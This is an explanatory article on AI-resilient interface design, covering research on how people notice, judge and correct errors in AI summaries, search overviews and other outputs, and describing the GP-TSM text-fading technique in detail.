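# AI-resilient interface design: presenting model outputs so that people notice, judge and correct errors

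## Why errors in AI output are hard to see

AI-resilient interface design is a strand of human–computer interaction research on how software should present AI output so that people can catch the mistakes in it. The term comes from Gu, Arawjo and colleagues' *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024). *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), a working draft by three of the same researchers, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, extends the idea to search and other tasks. Any system that summarises, searches or writes decides for the user what to include or leave out, what to rank first and how to word it. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* calls these decisions AI choices. Some are plainly wrong, while others would suit most people but are wrong for the person reading. An AI-resilient interface lets people notice such choices, judge them and recover from the bad ones with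 little extra effort. Earlier design guidelines often recommended easy ways to dismiss or correct an output, but people can't use these to fix an error they haven't noticed.

### A search for the chance of twins

Glassman vaguely remembered that older mothers have twins more often and wanted to know how the chance changes with age, so she typed "fraternal twins probability with maternal age" into Google. The AI-generated answer at the top of the results named the website BabyCenter.com and listed rates of 6.9%, 6.8%, 5.1% and 5.9% for successive age brackets above 35. It also included a reasonable-sounding explanation, from another source, of why women over 30 are more likely to conceive twins. Further down, a "People Also Ask" box listed percentages in the same range. The rates seemed surprisingly high to her, but the answer looked well cited and matched what she vaguely remembered.

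Then she clicked through to the source page. Google had copied the numbers correctly, but they described only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, where clinics commonly transfer several embryos in one cycle. Just before the copied figures, the page gave a rate for women under 35, which was higher than any of the others. Among these patients, twins did not become more common with age. They may well become more common with age among women who conceive without treatment, but these figures are not evidence of that.

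A reader who sees high figures for women over 35 and none for younger women will tend to guess the missing rate from experience, perhaps without noticing. Most people don't meet many twins, so the guess will be low. The "People Also Ask" box added false reassurance because it looked like a second source, although its numbers came from the same BabyCenter page as the AI-generated answer, with slightly different formatting.

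Glassman had better luck with a search for the daily dose of folate in pregnancy. Google returned two extracted answers that differed by a factor of ten, so she checked the original pages and learned that one of the doses applied only to pregnancies at higher risk of neural tube defects. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When a results page showed both an AI Overview (Google's generated answer) and a featured snippet (an answer box that links to a web page), the two were inconsistent in 33% of cases. An inconsistency gives readers a reason to look further, which they lack when the answers agree, even if both come from the same page.

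### Omission, hallucination and misrepresentation

Gu and colleagues sort the errors in automated summaries into three kinds. An omission leaves out something the reader needed. A hallucination adds something the source does not contain. A misrepresentation changes the source's meaning by rewording the text or dropping context. The answer about twins omitted the rate for women under 35 and misrepresented the remaining rates by dropping the words about assisted reproduction.

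Someone who has only the summary cannot reliably detect omissions, hallucinations or misrepresentations. Gu and colleagues compare omissions to the mistakes of a spam filter. A wrongly filtered message leaves no gap in the inbox, and the only way to find it is to go through the spam folder. Hallucinations are hard to spot because language models produce statistically likely text, so an invented detail tends to be plausible. For example, legal technology companies were already piloting AI-written summaries of case files for judges when Glassman and her co-authors wrote. If such a summary mentions a previous conviction, a judge cannot tell from that sentence whether the file mentions one too. To notice a misrepresentation, the reader has to compare the summary with the relevant passages of the source, and finding those may mean reading the whole file, which the summary was supposed to make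 unnecessary.

Whether a gap counts as an omission also depends on the reader. The judge may care about a circumstance of the offence that another reader would skip. Software can try to tailor summaries to individuals, but Gu and colleagues point out that it relies on coarse descriptions of people and cannot detect much of what a reader needs at a given moment. A better model would make fewer factual errors, but it would still have incomplete information about each reader's needs.

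Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes an error similar to the twins error in current chatbots. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of them by hand. Many replies were reliable, but where the four nations of the United Kingdom have different rules, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied everywhere. Each rule was real, and a reader in another nation would have had no hint that it did not apply there.

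Good prose makes errors harder to see. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, asked crowd workers to rate summaries by people and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without telling them who or what had written each one. On five-point scales, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. The gaps are modest, but coherence, where these two models did better, is the only one of these qualities that a reader can judge from the summary alone.

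How a system builds a summary affects which errors it can make. An extractive summary copies sentences or fragments word for word from the source, while an abstractive summary is written in new sentences. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Overviews in Academic Search* that copying lowers the risk of factual error but can produce disjointed text, whereas new sentences are more coherent but allow hallucination. Large language models have pushed the field towards abstractive summaries. Going back to extraction would not solve the problem. The "People Also Ask" answer about twins was a continuous excerpt from the BabyCenter page, and it was just as misleading as the generated answer.

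A second AI system that checks the first might help people catch more errors, as Glassman and colleagues concede. But the checker also has to choose what to flag, and because some of its choices will be wrong, the user has to judge those too.

Errors in AI output are hard to see because it takes effort to work out what a system has done and whether that is what one wanted. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman calls this effort the gulf of evaluation. The gulf is narrow when someone drags a file into a folder, since the file visibly moves. It is much wider for a summary of a sixty-page report, since checking the summary can mean reading all sixty pages. Glassman and colleagues argue that with AI features the gulf is often impractical or nearly impossible to cross, and they want interfaces to narrow it. Putting the evidence on the screen does not fully close the gulf, because people can look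 straight at something and fail to see it while their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness.

### How often current systems get things wrong

Researchers have studied Google's AI Overviews more closely than most such systems, partly because Google reports that over two billion people see them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared 98,020 of them with the full text of the pages the overviews cited. It judged 11.0% of these claims unsupported. Of all the claims checked, 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4% were ones on which the cited pages disagreed with each other. Two people re-labelled a sample of 100 verdicts and agreed with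 the model on 98.

The 11.0% rate is probably too high, because the crawler could not read social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim that might be based on them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues confusingly label the largest group of failures "omitted", meaning that the sources omit the claim. Gu and colleagues would call such a claim a hallucination.

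A claim-by-claim check of this kind cannot find true omissions, because it starts from what the overview contains. Finding them requires an independent list of what a good answer should include. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions with scoring criteria written by physicians. They put 3,611 of the questions to Google in September 2026 and had another model, GPT-4.1, grade the overviews. On a sample of earlier answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with one another. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Even for accuracy, 89% of the lost points were due to missing content and 11% to incorrect content.

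Potentially harmful errors were still frequent. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had identified specific inaccurate or dangerous claims in advance, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overview made at least one such claim for 22.2% of these questions. The completeness score deserves somewhat less weight, because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than search overviews.

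AI-written summaries of hospital stays can also look complete to a doctor while leaving out important facts. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that looks for these omissions. Two clinicians reviewed what it flagged for a small sample of 25 admissions, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary.

Newer models make fewer errors on simple questions of fact. The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times on 4,326 searches with known answers. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the resulting article, reports that 85% of answers were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to a newer model. Google objected that the question set contains mistakes and does not resemble what people really search for. Oumi also sells tools for detecting hallucinations,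 and it relied on AI judges that it had checked by hand on only a small sample. Even so, roughly 90% is a reasonable estimate of current accuracy on such questions. A system that accurate is arguably more treacherous than one that is right half the time, because long runs of correct answers give people little reason to stay alert.

### Accepting and rejecting

Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for other evidence and weighing it. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. People can also accept a wrong answer after careful thought because they don't know enough to recognize the error.

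To measure how well people notice errors, experimenters need to know which outputs are wrong, so they choose tasks with known answers and often plant errors at a fixed rate. Each participant judges a series of outputs, and the experimenters count how many wrong ones the participant accepts and how many right ones the participant rejects.

Someone who accepts a wrong answer from an AI might have made the same mistake unaided. To check this, researchers can ask for the participant's own answer first, then show the AI output, then ask for a final answer. A switch from right to wrong can then be attributed to the output. But people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who haven't. Alternatively, a control group can do the same tasks with no AI. If people with the AI do worse than the control group on items where its output is wrong, the output has misled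 them. Schott and colleagues mention a similar experiment, in which people searching with a language model became less accurate on deliberately hard items where the model gave them false facts. Trust questionnaires don't measure this effect, because a person can report low trust and still accept every output.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 10 of them are wrong, close to the rate Oumi found. One user accepts all 100. A more suspicious user catches 6 of the 10 errors but also rejects 15 answers that were right.

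| | Accepts everything | Suspicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 75 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 0 | 15 |
| Correct decisions | 90 | 81 |

The suspicious user overrelies far less, accepting 40% of the wrong answers against the other user's 100%, but makes fewer correct decisions overall, 81 against 90. Suspicion prevents 6 bad acceptances but causes 15 needless rejections, so it is better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (15 ÷ 6 = 2.5). That is surely true for a drug dose, but not for a pub quiz.

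The result also depends on what happens after a rejection. If the suspicious user works out the 21 rejected answers alone and gets a share *p* of them right, the final total is 75 + 21*p* correct answers. That exceeds 90 only when *p* is above roughly 71%, and the user has to do 21 tasks by hand.

So lower trust is not by itself an improvement. A third user who caught the same 6 errors but rejected only 2 right answers would make 94 correct decisions, more than either of the others, because they would tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately. Someone who rejected 21 answers at random would catch about 2 errors and reject about 19 right answers. Google puts the same warning that AI can make mistakes under every AI Overview, whether the answer is right or wrong. Unless the warning prompts people to check, it can only make them reject more right answers along with more wrong ones.

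## What makes an interface AI-resilient

An AI-resilient interface, unlike a blanket warning, has to help people notice, judge and recover from particular AI choices, including ones they simply dislike. Glassman and colleagues want this to take people little extra effort.

The effort condition rules out many tools that look adequate, such as a summary with the full report attached. If an interface helps people catch more bad choices but requires a lot of extra work, Glassman and colleagues consider it an improvement that falls short of the ideal.

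### The argument for showing choices and context

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can recover from a bad AI choice only if they notice it.
2. They can judge it well only if they have enough context to form their own opinion.
3. They can't rely on AI to tell them which choices need attention, because its explanations, its stated confidence and any second AI that checks it can all be confidently wrong.
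4. So the interface itself has to show people the choices and the context.

The claim about noticing is almost self-evident. Someone could escape an unnoticed error by redoing the whole task by hand, but then the AI would have saved no work. How often people fail to notice errors is an empirical question. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 conversations people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The model found some kind of failure in 63% of them, and in 79% of the failed conversations the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong.

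That figure probably overstates how often people miss errors. Most of the conversations contained only one message from the user, and some of those users may have spotted the problem and left. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share dropped to 50%. They also ran 2,000 of the old prompts through four newer models, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures again counted as invisible, but this was nearly automatic because no user was there to reply.

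Glassman and colleagues define enough context in two ways. Under the weaker definition, people have enough if they can form a well-informed opinion of their own, in parallel with the AI. Under the stronger one, they have enough only if no further context would change their minds. Without enough context, people either choose confidently and get something they wouldn't have wanted, or rely on gut feeling.

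The search for a folate dose shows how much the two versions differ. One page Google quoted gave a dose of 400 micrograms, and the text around the quotation showed that this was the recommendation in 1992. A reader who sees that text learns that the figure is old, but not whether it still holds. Even after finding a current source, she would have to see everything else to be sure that nothing would change her mind. The stronger version is therefore more useful to designers than to users, because a designer could give one group of people the interface and another the complete documents, then check whether they reach the same decisions.

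People who form their own opinion before seeing an AI's advice may also abandon it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which people answered a question, saw an AI's advice and then answered again. When the advice was wrong, the accuracy of 244 non-experts judging art fell from 51% to 34%. Among 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, accuracy on skin cases fell from 51% to 44%. Participants whose first answer was right kept it about two-thirds of the time in the art experiment and 85% of the time in the dermatology one. Experience may make people more likely to keep a correct opinion, but the tasks also differed. About half the first answers in both groups were wrong, so these opinions were hardly well-informed in Glassman and colleagues' sense.

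### Is an imperfect checker still worth having?

The third step of the argument is the easiest to overstate. Explanations, confidence scores and AI checkers can all be wrong. A confidence score, for example, protects people only if it is low when the answer is wrong, and a system can be most misleading when its confidence score is high. But these tools can still be useful even if they sometimes fail.

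Leaving false alarms aside, a checker helps even a completely trusting reader as long as it catches more errors than that reader would have found alone. Suppose a summary contains ten errors and a careful reader would find three of them unaided. If a checker flags six, a reader who confirms those and looks no further still finds three more. If it flags only two and the reader assumes everything else is correct, the reader finds one fewer. The bar is low for omissions, because someone who has only the summary finds almost none.

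Glassman and colleagues' own example supports this. When Glassman clicked through to the page about twins, her browser scrolled to the passage that matched her search and highlighted it. Software had picked that passage, which was the same one that had misled her. The highlight still helped because it took her to the part of the page that had the missing context.

Most of the argument still holds despite this objection. People need the source to judge what a checker flags and to find what it misses, so the objection gives designers no reason to hide it. But it does mean that AI being fallible is a poor reason to leave out a checker. Glassman and colleagues' own example of an AI-resilient interface uses a language model to fade the less important words in a text. The model can fade the wrong words, but readers can still read them.

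Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, showed 22 legal professionals prototypes that only retrieve existing text and display it in new ways, without generating any. This removes hallucinations, but the software still chooses what to retrieve and what to emphasize.

### How people miss a choice

Glassman and colleagues describe five ways in which a choice can go unnoticed. The simplest is that the interface hides the choice. A summary that replaces "shall" with "will", or "hereby assign" with "agree to assign", can completely change how an American lawyer understands a sentence, and readers can't tell from the summary that the wording changed. Hidden errors also tend to persist because users can't report what they haven't seen, which leaves developers without reports they could use to train a better model.

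People also overlook things in plain view. Glassman and colleagues cite the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, in which people watching students pass a ball fail to see someone in a gorilla suit walk among them. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes another classic experiment, from 1998, in which people talking to a stranger failed to notice when a different person took the stranger's place. People who miss a change like that can also miss a changed word in a contract.

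This is a serious objection to any design that relies on putting things on the screen. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026), a 59-person pilot study of how viewers miss small AI edits to images, proposes highlighting the region that viewers are most likely to overlook. Nobody has tested that display with users yet, and software would again be choosing what to highlight. The objection doesn't apply to Glassman and colleagues' definition, which requires that people notice a choice, not just that the interface displays it. So a designer can't tell whether an interface is AI-resilient by inspecting it, and someone has to test whether people catch the errors.

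Sometimes people notice that something has changed but can't tell what. If a program rearranges a cloud of points on the screen, a user sees movement everywhere and would have to remember the old layout to work out what the program did. Keeping the old layout beside the new one would help.

Other choices can go unnoticed because the interface presents the output as fact, or because the system makes the same choice so consistently that nobody thinks of an alternative. When Dow and colleagues asked people to comment on pairs of design prototypes, the participants talked about the differences and neglected what the designs had in common. Similarly, someone who reads one AI answer after another in the same format may never wonder what a different format would have included. Showing several different outputs together can make such choices visible.

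Finally, people may see a choice, understand it and decide not to think about it, as most do with updated terms and conditions. Habit makes this worse, because people may click the usual button before reading what it does.

Showing more information on the screen solves only the problem of hidden choices. It can make people more likely to overlook what is shown, because each new item competes with the others for attention.

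### When there is no best choice

Whether a suggestion for the next sentence of an essay is good depends on what the writer believes, whom she is trying to persuade and how she wants to sound. Only she knows these things, and she may still be working some of them out. Glassman and colleagues argue that the same is true of much of what people now use AI for, including brainstorming, searching, summarizing and writing. Users could describe their situation to the system in more detail, but that takes effort, and they may not know which details matter.

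It isn't clear what the ideal system would do. According to Glassman and colleagues, it could guess exactly what the user wants, offer a range of options so the user can recognize a good one, or challenge the user in the hope of reaching a result the user will later prefer. A system that guesses perfectly would never offer a range or a challenge, so a designer has to decide which of the three to aim for.

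What people want can also change when they see more information. Glassman hadn't thought to ask whether the right folate dose depends on the person until she saw the conflicting doses. A system that answered her original question perfectly might never have led her to ask this one.

Tasks with no best choice are also hard to study. Researchers can count factual errors using an answer key, but they have no such key for what a particular writer would have wanted to say.

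### Five hard cases

Glassman and colleagues audit several familiar kinds of software against their definition. The audits are arguments about where people will have trouble, based on how each interface works rather than on new experiments.

A spam folder makes the filter's errors easy to judge, because the full message is there, and easy to correct, because one click restores it. But it doesn't help people notice the errors, and that is enough to keep it from being AI-resilient. Glassman and Kummerfeld have both had this problem with forwarded mail. The account that forwards their mail keeps whatever it classes as spam, so they have to look for those messages in a separate folder. They have found messages there that they should have answered, and now check regularly. Experienced users can make up for a bad interface by forming a habit, but they have to keep it up indefinitely because the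 filter might make a mistake on any day.

A recommender system, such as a streaming service's film recommender, hides even more. Users see the top of a ranking and effectively never see what is far down the list. They also can't see how their ratings affect the list. Glassman and colleagues point to an experimental film recommender that Harper and colleagues built in 2015. Users could adjust the ranking formula and immediately see which films each adjustment added or removed. Participants significantly preferred the lists they got this way. This is evidence that people like to see and control the choices, but it doesn't show that they found good films that the system had ranked low.

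The scatter plot of documents is the most instructive case because it seems to hide nothing. Analysts use these plots to explore large collections, such as thousands of survey responses. Software turns each document into a long list of numbers meant to capture its meaning, often sorts the documents into groups, and then reduces the lists to two dimensions. Each document becomes a dot, and similar documents should end up close together. The analyst hovers over a dot to read its document.

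To check whether the software has grouped the right documents, an analyst has to hover over one dot, remember its text and hover over another. Glassman and colleagues compare this to the card game in which players turn over one card at a time to find matching pairs. A collection of 1,000 documents contains 499,500 possible pairs. Automatic cluster labels are of limited help, because each names one thing that the nearby documents share and doesn't show the exceptions. Checking the outliers first can miss errors, because a dot is an outlier only by the software's own measure of similarity. A document that is unusual in a way the software doesn't measure can appear in the middle of a cluster. The analyst could change the software's settings, but wouldn't know which one to adjust without seeing what is wrong.

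Glassman and colleagues call such plots superficially AI-resilient but not functionally so. Access to all the data isn't enough if nobody could realistically read and compare it. Better algorithms would place more dots sensibly, but the analyst still couldn't see which dots were misplaced.

Whether a machine translation interface is AI-resilient depends on the user. Showing the original sentence beside its translation gives bilingual readers all the context they need, but it doesn't help someone who can't read the original language. Somebody who knows a little of the language may notice the worst mistakes. Glassman and colleagues suggest that matching up the words of the two texts and adding short glosses could help readers who don't know the language. Spoken translations are harder to check than written ones because listeners can't go back to them, although the other person in the conversation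 may notice that something has gone wrong.

Code completion comes closest to being AI-resilient. The programmer can see the suggested code, consult the rest of the program and reject the suggestion, and knows what the program is supposed to do. But the programmer may accept code because it looks plausible at a glance. Glassman and colleagues suspect that this happened in an earlier experiment in which programmers did worse with AI assistance than without it. Even a careful reader may miss a bug or not realize that a more efficient solution exists. Some tools list alternatives in a menu but leave the programmer to work out how they differ.

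Displaying code differently might hold people's attention better. Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Structure*, tracked the eyes of 53 people as they read three short Java programs. One program appeared all at once and one appeared character by character. The third appeared in order of its structure, so that people saw the empty frame of a loop before the details inside it. Code that appeared gradually drew fewer but longer looks than code that appeared all at once. Participants said the structured version helped them see the overall shape of the program.

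It is unclear whether they would also find more bugs. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues in which background styling changed where novices looked in a code editor but did not significantly change how well they understood the code.

### Explanations, trust and earlier guidelines

An explanation tells people why a system made a choice, while context gives them what they need to make the choice themselves. Suppose Google had explained its answer about twins by saying that the passage closely matched the query and came from a well-known website. Even if accurate, this explanation would not have helped Glassman. She needed to know that the figures came from women who had used assisted reproduction, which had nothing to do with why Google picked the passage.

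People may also ignore explanations. In an experiment reported in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants missed an attention test hidden in the AI's explanations. The researchers admit that they hid it too well. They had also put it in the easiest task, where the AI agreed with everyone's correct first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% before people saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards. The missed test is therefore weak evidence against explanations in general, but it shows that people can complete a task correctly without reading the explanation.

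Trust calibration means matching one's trust in a system to how reliable it is. It helps people decide whether to use a system at all, but helps them much less to judge a particular output. Someone who knows that about one in ten claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support still doesn't know which claims those are. Glassman and colleagues argue that people don't need to calibrate their trust as precisely when the interface lets them catch individual errors, and that seeing those errors may also help them adjust their trust.

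Trust based on experience can also become outdated. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which 100 people made 30 chess decisions with AI advice. For one group, the adviser's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth decision. The group's final answers were 70% correct over the ten decisions before the drop, 21% over the next five and 33% over the last five. The answers people gave before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop, so the advice caused the decline. People had learned to trust the adviser and were slow to stop when it got worse. They might have done better if they could have judged each piece of advice on its merits, but the experiment didn't test that.

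In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, people estimated their own performance on logic problems more accurately after a tutorial, but their answers did not clearly improve when the AI was wrong. The experiment concerns how well people know their own abilities more than how much they trust AI. Liu also developed these measures while looking at the same data, so they need testing on new experiments. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that better calibration leads to better decisions.

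Glassman and colleagues contrast their idea most directly with *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019). The researchers behind the guidelines, mostly from Microsoft, reduced 168 candidate recommendations to 18, and 49 design practitioners looked for examples of them in 20 popular products. Two of the guidelines are to make it easy to dismiss or ignore unwanted AI services, and to make it easy to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong, but these only help people who know that something is wrong.

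One practitioner praised an email program because users could mark a message as important when the AI had failed to do so, but users have to find the message first. Another thought that a shopping site handled dismissal well because its recommendations were unobtrusive and easy to scroll past. That is fine for advertising, but when AI output is easy to ignore, users may also miss its mistakes.

The contrast is a little unfair to the guidelines as a whole. Amershi and colleagues warn that automatic filtering can hide information, with serious consequences. They also recommend telling users how often the system may make mistakes, offering explanations, and doing less when the system is unsure of the user's goal, for instance by suggesting several words instead of completing one automatically. The practitioners found that products often violated the guideline on explanations, so part of the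 problem is that companies don't follow existing advice.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) combined Microsoft's list with those of Google and Apple and sorted almost 200 guidelines into twelve categories. These include errors, explanations, confidence and multiple options, but none is about helping people notice what the AI has chosen. One guideline on confidence is to avoid showing results when confidence is low. That spares users some bad answers, but if the interface doesn't show that something was left out, it creates the kind of hidden choice that worries Glassman and colleagues.

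### Effort, and users who are wrong

More context usually means more to read. Glassman and colleagues accept that this may slow people down, and that beyond some point people will stop using the interface. But they argue that people may accept or even want the extra work when the stakes are high, and that careful design can reduce it. They support the claim about high stakes only by argument, and a busy judge might well disagree. They support the claim about design with one worked example, their method of fading text, which they believe fully meets the definition. This success shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable for reading documents, but not that a designer could avoid it in a film recommender or a spoken translation.

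The definition also depends heavily on the user's judgment. Glassman and colleagues admit that they have generally assumed the user knows best. They suggest treating users as right about what serves them at the moment, and letting them change their minds as they see the AI's choices and the alternatives. A more forceful system might lead people to a better view faster, but it might also be wrong about their situation and talk them out of a sound judgment. Glassman and colleagues leave this question open and cite no experiment that settles it.

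The suggestion is reasonable for matters of taste. If a writer rejects a sentence because she dislikes it, nobody else is a better judge of whether she should have kept it, though she may later regret the choice herself.

Users are often wrong on questions of fact, and Glassman's later work accounts for this. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman apply AI-resilience to the courts in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*. They would encourage judges to rely strongly on a machine's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend when it is better than their own, while helping judges who do better than the machine to recognize this. They cite research by Angelova and colleagues, where around 10% of judges outperformed such a tool. If an interface made all judges more willing to overrule the tool, most of their predictions would probably not improve.

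An interface that made everyone harder to persuade would look good in an experiment that contained only wrong advice. Liu's reanalysis of the art experiment suggests that this risk is real. The people who did best when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42), and some of them were probably just harder to persuade. The pattern was weaker in the dermatology experiment.

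## Fading parts of a text instead of summarising it

Glassman and colleagues give only one example of a fully AI-resilient interface, a way of displaying documents for people who want to skim. Gu and colleagues built it and call it grammar-preserving text saliency modulation, or GP-TSM. Text saliency is how strongly a word stands out from its neighbours. Where a summary would leave out a phrase, GP-TSM prints it in a lighter grey that people can still read. The whole document stays on the page in its original order, and the words that remain black form grammatical sentences, so people can skim by reading only the black words.

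GP-TSM can't hallucinate a detail, because it adds no words. It greys the phrases a summary would omit and leaves them where the author put them. It can still misrepresent the text, since the black words may form a sentence that is false without the grey ones, but the reader can see the grey words on the same line.

One of the 18 participants in Gu and colleagues' main experiment complained that the software sometimes greyed out transition words, which made it hard to follow the logic from one sentence to the next. Gu and colleagues count the complaint as evidence that readers can notice the model's choices and recover from them. This is weak evidence, because a pattern that recurs throughout a text is much easier to spot than a single important qualifier that has been faded. Someone who reads only the black words is in effect reading an extractive summary and will miss whatever it omits.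 The advantage of GP-TSM is that readers can check an omission by glancing at the grey words instead of searching through another document.

Even fading doesn't suit some readers. One of the legal professionals whom Swoopes and colleagues interviewed would use GP-TSM only to refresh their memory after reading the full text. Another called it "totally useless", because a lawyer has to read every word and even a comma can be critical.

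### How the software chooses the shades

Gu and colleagues first tried a parser, which is software that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and cut branches off that structure. The parser made mistakes that led to ungrammatical sentences, and the cuts often removed important adjectives and noun phrases. They then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4. The final procedure works like this:

1. The software sends GPT-4 one paragraph and asks it to delete words or phrases that add little to the meaning. The prompt tells GPT-4 to keep the text readable and not to add or change any words. Because the quality of the answers varies, the software makes the same request eight times.
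2. It compares each answer with the paragraph. GPT-4 sometimes rewrites the text despite the instruction, so the software removes any words GPT-4 has added and restores any it has replaced.
3. It gives each of the eight repaired candidates a score between 0 and 1.
4. It keeps the candidate with the highest score, which becomes the input for the next round.
5. It stops when none of the eight candidates deletes anything.
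6. It shades each word according to the round in which that word disappeared. Words that went in the first round get the lightest grey, words that went later get darker greys, and words that survived every round stay black.

The score is a plain average of four numbers:

score = (fidelity + length + lack of paraphrase + grammar) ÷ 4

The software measures fidelity by converting the original and shortened paragraphs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculating how similar the lists are. The length score is highest when the candidate is 85% as long as the previous version. The score for lack of paraphrase falls with each word that GPT-4 added or replaced, even though the software has already undone those changes. For grammar, GPT-4 grades the repaired text as correct (1), moderately grammatical (0.5) or bad (0). This check has to come after the repair because restoring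 an original word can make a sentence ungrammatical if GPT-4 had adjusted it to fit its cuts.

Each round aims to keep 85% of the remaining words, so the cuts are small and the text can have several shades. If every round hit this target exactly, about 52% of the words would still be black after four rounds (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52). Simple paragraphs go through fewer rounds than complicated ones because GPT-4 sooner runs out of words to delete.

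Despite the method's name, this procedure does not guarantee good grammar. Suppose a moderately grammatical candidate scores 0.5 for grammar, 0.96 for fidelity and 1 for both length and lack of paraphrase. Its average of 0.865 would beat the 0.85 of a perfectly grammatical candidate that scores 0.90 for fidelity, 0.80 for length and 0.70 for lack of paraphrase. Rejecting every candidate with a grammar score below 1 would prevent this, although GPT-4 would still be grading its own output.

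The method doesn't firmly protect meaning either. The steps Gu and colleagues describe include no limit on how much the meaning may change, although their comparison with earlier methods says that cutting stops when any further cut would exceed such a limit. Fidelity makes up a quarter of the score, and the process ends only when GPT-4 stops deleting words.

### One sentence in three rounds

The method works on whole paragraphs, but one invented sentence is enough to show how the levels fit together. Suppose GPT-4 makes the following cuts, and none of the eight candidates in the fourth round deletes anything.

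| Round | Words deleted | What remains | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | The drug, which the company launched in March, lowered blood pressure in most patients under sixty, although nearly a third of them reported headaches during the first week of treatment. | 30 words |
| 1 | which the company launched in March | The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients under sixty, although nearly a third of them reported headaches during the first week of treatment. | 24 words |
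| 2 | of them; of treatment | The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients under sixty, although nearly a third reported headaches during the first week. | 20 words |
| 3 | under sixty; nearly | The drug lowered blood pressure in most patients, although a third reported headaches during the first week. | 17 words |

The reader sees the original 30 words once, in four shades, rather than these four versions. The clause about the launch is the lightest, "of them" and "of treatment" are a little darker, "under sixty" and "nearly" are darker still, and the other 17 words are black. Because each round starts from the result of the last one, every level contains all the words of the shorter levels. The reader can therefore skip everything lighter than the shade she chooses and still have a grammatical sentence. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier work on summaries at several levels of detail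 rewrote the text for each level, so the levels didn't overlap in this way.

The third round introduces a serious error. A woman of seventy who reads only the black words will think the drug worked for most patients, when the sentence reports results only for patients under sixty. An ordinary summary made of the same 17 words would give her no hint of this, but GP-TSM prints "under sixty" directly after "patients", in the darkest grey.

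The scoring would probably not catch the mistake. The shortened sentence is grammatical, contains no new words and is exactly 85% as long as the version before it. Its fidelity score is unlikely to fall much, since nearly everything else in the sentence is unchanged.

Researchers who worked on shortening sentences before GP-TSM ran into the same problem. *Neural Extractive Text Summarization with Syntactic Compression* (2019) reports a manual check of 40 machine-made summaries, in one of which removing only a handful of adjectives slightly changed the meaning. *Compressive Summarization with Plausibility and Salience Modeling* (2020) separately tests whether a phrase can be deleted without making the sentence ungrammatical or untrue, and whether the phrase matters for the summary. In the paper's example, deleting every phrase that passed the first test lost key information. Deleting only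 those that were also unimportant kept the main content and shortened the text by 28%. GP-TSM has GPT-4 judge both in a single prompt, so readers can't tell from the shading whether a word is grey because it is grammatically optional or because it is unimportant.

### Why grey, why paragraphs and why no slider

Gu and colleagues found it difficult to choose between fading the less important words and bolding the important ones. They chose fading because bold type grabs attention, whereas they wanted to show people what they could skip. They also worried that frequent bold type would tire readers in a long document. Another advantage of grey is that it comes in many shades. In early trials they varied the colour and width of the letters, but participants found the meaning of these changes less clear. Their case against bold is mostly untested, since neither of their two experiments included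 a bold version of GP-TSM.

The lightest grey has to meet the contrast standards in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a widely used set of rules for making websites readable. Without a limit, the least important words could be so faint that readers would overlook them, and GP-TSM would have the same weakness as a summary.

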